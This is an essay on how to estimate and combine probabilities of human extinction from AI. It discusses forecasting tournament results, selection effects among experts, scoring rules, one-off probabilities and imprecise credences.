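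Employees of AI companies are database-experts on unreleased systems, meaning they have information that others lack. Superforecasters are closer to analysts, who are skilled at weighing evidence. If a superforecaster gives extinction a probability of 0.4% but hasn't read an incident report that you have, you should try to guess what probability they would give after reading it. To make that guess, you may have to do the hardest part of the analysis yourself.

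Nobody seems to have all the relevant knowledge. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew more than other respondents about the theory of AI safety, but slightly less about some machine learning concepts. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce artificial general intelligence, a view shared by only 27% of all respondents. It may therefore make sense to defer to different people on different steps of a model like Carlsmith's. Machine learning researchers may be the best guide to what AI will be able to do, and people who have studied governments or disasters may know more about how society would respond.

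How we should combine expert opinions also depends on whether the experts have the same information. Imagine that two employees at different companies each put the probability of doom at 1%, then raised it to 20% because of something they learned at work. If they both read the same report, a person who trusts them should also estimate 20%. If they saw two independent pieces of evidence, each piece multiplied the odds by about 25, and the combined probability is 86%. Averaging their estimates would give 20% in both cases. So we need to know what changed the experts' estimates, and company secrecy can make that difficult to find out.

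### How well forecasters have done

We can check some of what experts and superforecasters predicted in the 2022 tournament. The tournament had 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to have known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

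| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If these were independent tests, the odds that the experts understood AI progress better would rise about 65-fold. But a single mistake, such as underestimating how quickly language models would improve, may have lowered all four of the superforecasters' estimates. In that case, the four results provide little more evidence than one would.

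Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters didn't beat a simple forecast that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, which supports combining opinions, but it didn't beat the trend forecast either.

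The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero. Neither side can therefore claim that the best forecasters agree with it.

Later forecasts were also too slow. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. One reader replied that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the earlier leading models had solved three between them, so the jump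 was smaller than it looked.

Superforecasters have since become less skeptical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a ten-level scale of technological impact, with electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average expectation for AI by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This roughly halved the gap between the groups, so the superforecasters' mistakes in 2022 may be a poor guide to how they judge AI now.

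Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and AI experts less so, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he found that he had also underestimated progress in his own forecasts.

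### Does this skill carry over to extinction?

An accurate estimate of extinction risk depends on more than being right about what AI can do. In Carlsmith's six-step model, for example, only the first premise is about whether people can build sufficiently capable AI. Raising that premise's probability from 65% to 95% and leaving the others unchanged increases the total from 5.1% to 7.5%. The new total is about 1.5 times the old one, while the experts' median estimate of extinction in the tournament was about eight times the superforecasters'.

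Faster progress could also make the later steps more likely, because people would have less time to prepare. The institute's panel seems to think so, since its median probability of an AI catastrophe was five times as high for rapid progress as for slow progress. So someone who went from being sure of slow progress to being sure of rapid progress might reasonably multiply their estimate by about five. Most people would need to change theirs by less, because they weren't certain of either.

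We also can't assume that people who foresaw AI's capabilities will foresee its effects. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, underestimated what the systems could do but correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. A skeptic about extinction could have been wrong about every test score and still be right about how society copes. But a normal economy is weak evidence of safety if the danger comes only from systems more capable than today's.

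Researchers usually find out whether a skill carries over to a new task by testing people on that task. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* why this works badly for existential risk. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and it is hard to find short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones. Scoring also has trouble distinguishing an exaggerated estimate of a small risk from an accurate one.

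Even fairly similar forecasting questions can require different skills. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that such systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. Humans may not have the same weakness, but skill at predicting test scores a few years ahead probably doesn't carry over fully to predicting human extinction.

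### Who becomes an expert?

A group's beliefs also depend on how people join it. Suppose 1,000 students study the arguments for AI doom, and everyone who finds them convincing becomes a safety researcher and nobody else does. If doom is coming, 300 students are convinced, and if it isn't, 150 are. In both cases, every safety researcher believes in doom, so their agreement isn't evidence either way. The share of students who were convinced would be good evidence, but surveys of safety researchers don't measure it.

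Selection can make other groups look too relaxed. Imagine an AI company with 100 employees, 30 of whom think the company's work could cause extinction. If 20 of those 30 resign, the share of employees who are worried falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. A journalist who interviews only the people who left will find that all of them are worried.

People don't become superforecasters because of their opinions about AI, which is an advantage. But they earn the title on questions about the near future, where dramatic events are rare. Someone who habitually predicts that nothing dramatic will happen can do well on such questions, as the success of the no-change rule suggests. If superforecasters would give extinction a tiny probability whether or not it was coming, their opinion has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

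The people we hear from may not be typical of their own group either. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that people who feel uncertain are less likely to speak up, and expected few of the forum's readers to put doom above 99% in a poll. If so, public debates make both sides look more confident than they are.

We don't know the size of any of these effects, so we can't simply correct for them. It helps to ask experts for their reasoning as well as a number, since, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* puts it, probabilities "carry no authority by themselves". The reasoning can also show what an estimate assumes. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Anyone who used those estimates to argue against regulation would have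 misunderstood them.

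## Is any single number justified?

Experts' reasons can support a number only if there is a good way to get from the reasons to the number. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is no good way to do this for AI extinction. They say a forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by pointing to past cases, deducing the probability from a theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgment, and that none of these works here.

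Car insurers estimate how likely a driver is to have an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. There is never one correct class, since an insurer could group drivers by city, age or type of car, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For AI extinction, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

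A theory can sometimes substitute for missing cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI will need by assuming that it must do about as many computations as a brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't tell us whether people could control the AI. Models like Carlsmith's can't replace such a theory either, because their inputs are judgments.

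The remaining basis for a number is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons forecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. One example was that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, and wipe out humanity by accident. They conclude that the numbers are guesses, and that combining them doesn't help if the forecasters share biases.

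If they are right, both the outcome-based view and the consensus-based view have a problem. On the outcome-based view, an estimate might still be correct if it matches the share of futures that end in extinction, but nobody could tell whether theirs did. Someone who follows expert opinion would have little reason to think that it reflects the actual risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on extinction forecasts. They think a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that "experts say 10%" isn't one if the experts can't explain the 10%. They don't object to these forecasts as an academic activity, and they largely agree that one-off events can have probabilities in principle.

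### Can a track record show whose number to trust?

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by having been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a track record says almost nothing about how well someone judges very small probabilities. Their argument uses two scoring rules. One is the Brier score, the squared distance used earlier for the coin under the cup. The other is the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

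penalty = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Lower penalties are better, and under both rules forecasters can expect the lowest penalty when they report what they believe.

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
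| 1 in a million | Almost 1 | 13.8 | Almost 0 | 0.000001 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

Someone who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million has overestimated it by a factor of 10,000. But the event will almost certainly not happen, and if it doesn't, the penalty for that estimate will be tiny.

Suppose two forecasters, Fay and Gwen, both know the true probability of every event they forecast. Fay reports it, and Gwen does the same but never reports less than 1%. They forecast different events, and in each set the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Fay is the better forecaster, but according to Narayanan and Kapoor, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that Fay had the better score.

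The numbers are so large because Gwen's habit affects only the 1% of events that have a true probability below 1%, and costs her little even there. If ε is her minimum of 0.01, her average penalty is higher than Fay's by an amount proportional to ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score. Luck also affects both averages, and its effect shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. To detect a difference half as large, we therefore need four times as many forecasts. This gives

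- logarithmic score: 1/ε⁴ = 100 million forecasts
- Brier score: 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion forecasts

These are rough figures. A fuller calculation, which keeps the constants, gives about two billion and two trillion.

Much of the difficulty comes from giving Fay and Gwen different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores would be identical on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 events would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would have true probabilities below 1%. Larger mistakes would take fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to 300 separate events that are really one-in-a-million. If 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one happening, so it would be suspicious if none did. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call this kind of overestimation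 "empirically undetectable".

But this doesn't help much with extinction. It would take about 30,000 events to catch someone who says 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, and nobody has even 300 questions that closely resemble AI extinction. A person might exaggerate the risk of coups but judge AI well, or the reverse. The example also assumes that Fay and Gwen know the true probabilities, whereas people disagree about AI extinction because they don't know the true probability.

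Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. A forecast of 0% can lead to an infinite penalty, so they think an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range. In a footnote, they say the rules reward reporting the mean of the range, although the median might be closer to what we intuitively call a belief. For instance, someone who is 90% confident that the chance of extinction is 0.1%, and 10% confident that it is 30%, has a median of 0.1% and a mean of about 3%. But as with the ten ferries, the mean is the right credence for this person, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

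### Numbers for events that happen once

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* replies to people who think probabilities make sense only for things we can repeat, such as drawing balls from an urn. Alexander points out that we already call one-off events "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but Andromeda is less likely because it would require new physics. Percentages let us express such differences without inventing more adjectives.

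He also gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, saying that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would give a similar number, the number changes sensibly with the news, and an oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked a number at random. Alexander thinks we should call such a number the chance of impeachment, though anyone with a philosophical objection can call it a "shmrobability" as long as they use it in the same way.

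A p(doom) has fewer of these properties. Nobody can check whether a forecaster's extinction estimates are calibrated, good forecasters disagree widely, and we can't compare the long-run results of people who relied on different numbers. So Alexander shows that a one-time event can have a good probability estimate, but not that anyone has a good one for AI extinction. He agrees that people should hold their probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment, but thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

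The Cosmos Institute essay rejects this defense, citing the philosopher Alan Hájek's argument that people who treat probability as a degree of belief need reference classes too. Before giving AI extinction a number, a person has to decide whether to think of it as a technology going wrong, a species dying out or a change in the nature of intelligence, and each description suggests a different figure. The essay also objects that people who appeal to "shmrobability" want to treat the number as rough shorthand and still use it as a serious basis for policy. It argues that they should stop multiplying the number by the value of humanity's future if it is only shorthand, and should be able to say what would show it was wrong if they want to base policy on it.

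People who defend forecasts of unique events can answer that a number is useful partly because we can watch it change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Some news articles in those weeks confidently said that Russia wouldn't invade. Changes in p(doom) could be informative in the same way. If one person's estimate jumps after a major AI-enabled cyberattack and another's hardly moves, the second person may have expected the attack. This is a good reason to publish and update estimates, but it doesn't show that any of them is accurate.

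Refusing to give a number doesn't make the risk low. The Cosmos Institute essay says that AI risk deserves attention, and notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that policies should also work well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, which may be a good political principle but isn't evidence that extinction is unlikely.

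### Hinton's 10%

According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), the BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton in September whether he put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also called it "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

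Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026)). Yet in Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’*, Huang gives a "0 per cent chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. He may have been speaking loosely, and a low figure is easier to defend for the next few years than for a decade. Taken literally, though, zero is as extreme as an estimate can be. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence could raise it, because zero odds multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still zero.

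Hinton's remarks are less contradictory than they sound. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese article about his interview with the Guardian, reports that he was trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, not to predict anything. If someone told you that a car had a 10% chance of overturning, he said, you wouldn't get in. The exact figure hardly matters for this purpose, since most people would also refuse at 3%. But Hinton also rules out 1%, and he needs a reason for that, even if rejecting 1% takes less evidence than choosing between 10% and 15%.

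### A range instead of a number

Someone who finds 1% foolish but can't choose between 5% and 30% might prefer not to choose. Some philosophers think this can be perfectly rational, and that a person can have an imprecise credence, which is a set of probabilities instead of just one. Suppose someone's credence in extinction is 1% to 50%. They decline to weigh the numbers in that range against each other at all. If they considered every number equally likely to be right, they could take the average and would be back to a single number.

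Ranges capture something about how people think. If 20% of the balls in an urn were red, many people couldn't say whether AI extinction is more or less likely than drawing a red ball, and they still couldn't if the share rose to 21%. Someone whose credence in extinction was exactly 20% would judge drawing a red ball more likely after that increase. Christiano's comment that he might say 33% one day and 66% another also sounds more like a range than a single number.

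Ranges can also show how much evidence someone has. Alexander compares a fair coin, a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and a mystery process with two possible outcomes, one arbitrarily labeled "heads". He would give heads a 50% probability in all three cases, because a probability describes the balance between the outcomes, not how much we know. A supporter of ranges could say 50% for the fair coin and 10% to 90% for the other two.

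But people with precise credences can express this difference too, by how readily they would change their minds. After ten heads in a row, someone certain that a coin is fair should still give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. Someone who began by thinking the coin's chance of heads was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% should now say 11/12, or about 92%.

People who hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number have difficulty learning from evidence. The usual method is to apply Bayes' rule to every number in the range. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 10 turns a range of 1% to 50% into one of 9% to 91%, so good evidence seems to leave the person less certain. In terms of odds, the range is as wide as it was, since the top is still 99 times the bottom. It can narrow only if the same finding has a different likelihood ratio for different numbers in the range.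 This happens with repeated coin tosses, which gradually bring together different opinions about the coin's bias, but we can't repeat the development of advanced AI. Someone whose range is everything between 0 and 100% is even worse off, because no evidence short of proof will change it.

Ranges also make some decisions harder. Suppose a restriction on AI is worth imposing only if the probability of extinction without it is above some threshold. If the threshold is 0.5%, a person whose range is 1% to 50% can support the restriction without choosing a single estimate. If the threshold is 5%, they can't decide from the range alone, because it includes numbers both above and below the threshold. A government could go by the worst case, but it would then be treating the probability as 50% and ignoring the rest of the range.

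Going by the worst case can also lead people to turn down free money. Suppose your credence that a certain law will pass is 10% to 80%, and someone offers you these bets one after the other:

| Bet | If the law passes | If it doesn't | Expected result at 10% | Expected result at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Second | Lose $10 | Win $15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |

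Each bet looks bad at one end of your range, so you refuse both, although accepting both would have earned you $5 whatever happened. You can avoid this by considering the bets together, but people often don't know what choices they will face next.

### Does ignorance point to the middle?

shminux had accepted estimates anywhere from 10% to 90%, but nothing more extreme. It is tempting to think that the less we know, the closer to 50% we should stay. Alexander writes that someone with no knowledge at all of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. He adds that nobody is in this position. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which suggests a low starting point, and also that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. His own figure for this century was 20%.

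Complete ignorance about whether AI will cause extinction leads to 50% only with a further assumption. The mystery process doesn't need one, because Alexander chose arbitrarily which outcome to call "heads", so we could swap the two labels without changing anything we know. Extinction and survival aren't interchangeable in this way. To get 50%, we have to apply the principle of indifference to them, and it would give a different answer if we listed three possibilities instead of two.

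Another argument for 50% is that it is the safest forecast. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 50% always receives a penalty of 0.25, whereas any other forecast risks a larger one. This is a reason to hedge, but it applies equally to any yes-or-no question, including whether aliens will land next year, so it doesn't show that extinction is as likely as survival.

shminux's range from 10% to 90% depends on a similar assumption. If a field has no tested theory, its arguments and findings should be fairly weak evidence either way. Suppose that everything alignment researchers have found so far can multiply or divide the odds of extinction by at most 9. The table shows where people could end up.

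| Starting credence | Lowest reasonable estimate | Highest reasonable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 8% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 90% |

Only someone who starts at 50% gets shminux's range. Someone who starts at 1%, perhaps because technologies have so rarely threatened the whole species, can't get above about 8%. The immaturity of the field is therefore a reason to stay fairly close to one's starting estimate, which might not be near 50%. shminux was right that the field by itself can't justify extreme confidence, but a low estimate may be based mostly on what people know about other technologies.

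If reasonable people can start anywhere from 1% to 50%, the table allows estimates from 0.1% to 90%. That range excludes Huang's zero and the 99.99% that Axios attributes to the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, but it includes nearly every survey median. The limit of 9 is invented, and a pessimist who thinks the existing arguments are much stronger will reject it.

Anyone who finds such a range too wide to be useful can decline to give a number, but they may still have to make choices that depend on how likely extinction is. A company that trains a more powerful AI system because nobody can estimate the risk is treating the risk as low enough to accept, and a government that bans the system for the same reason is treating the risk as too high.
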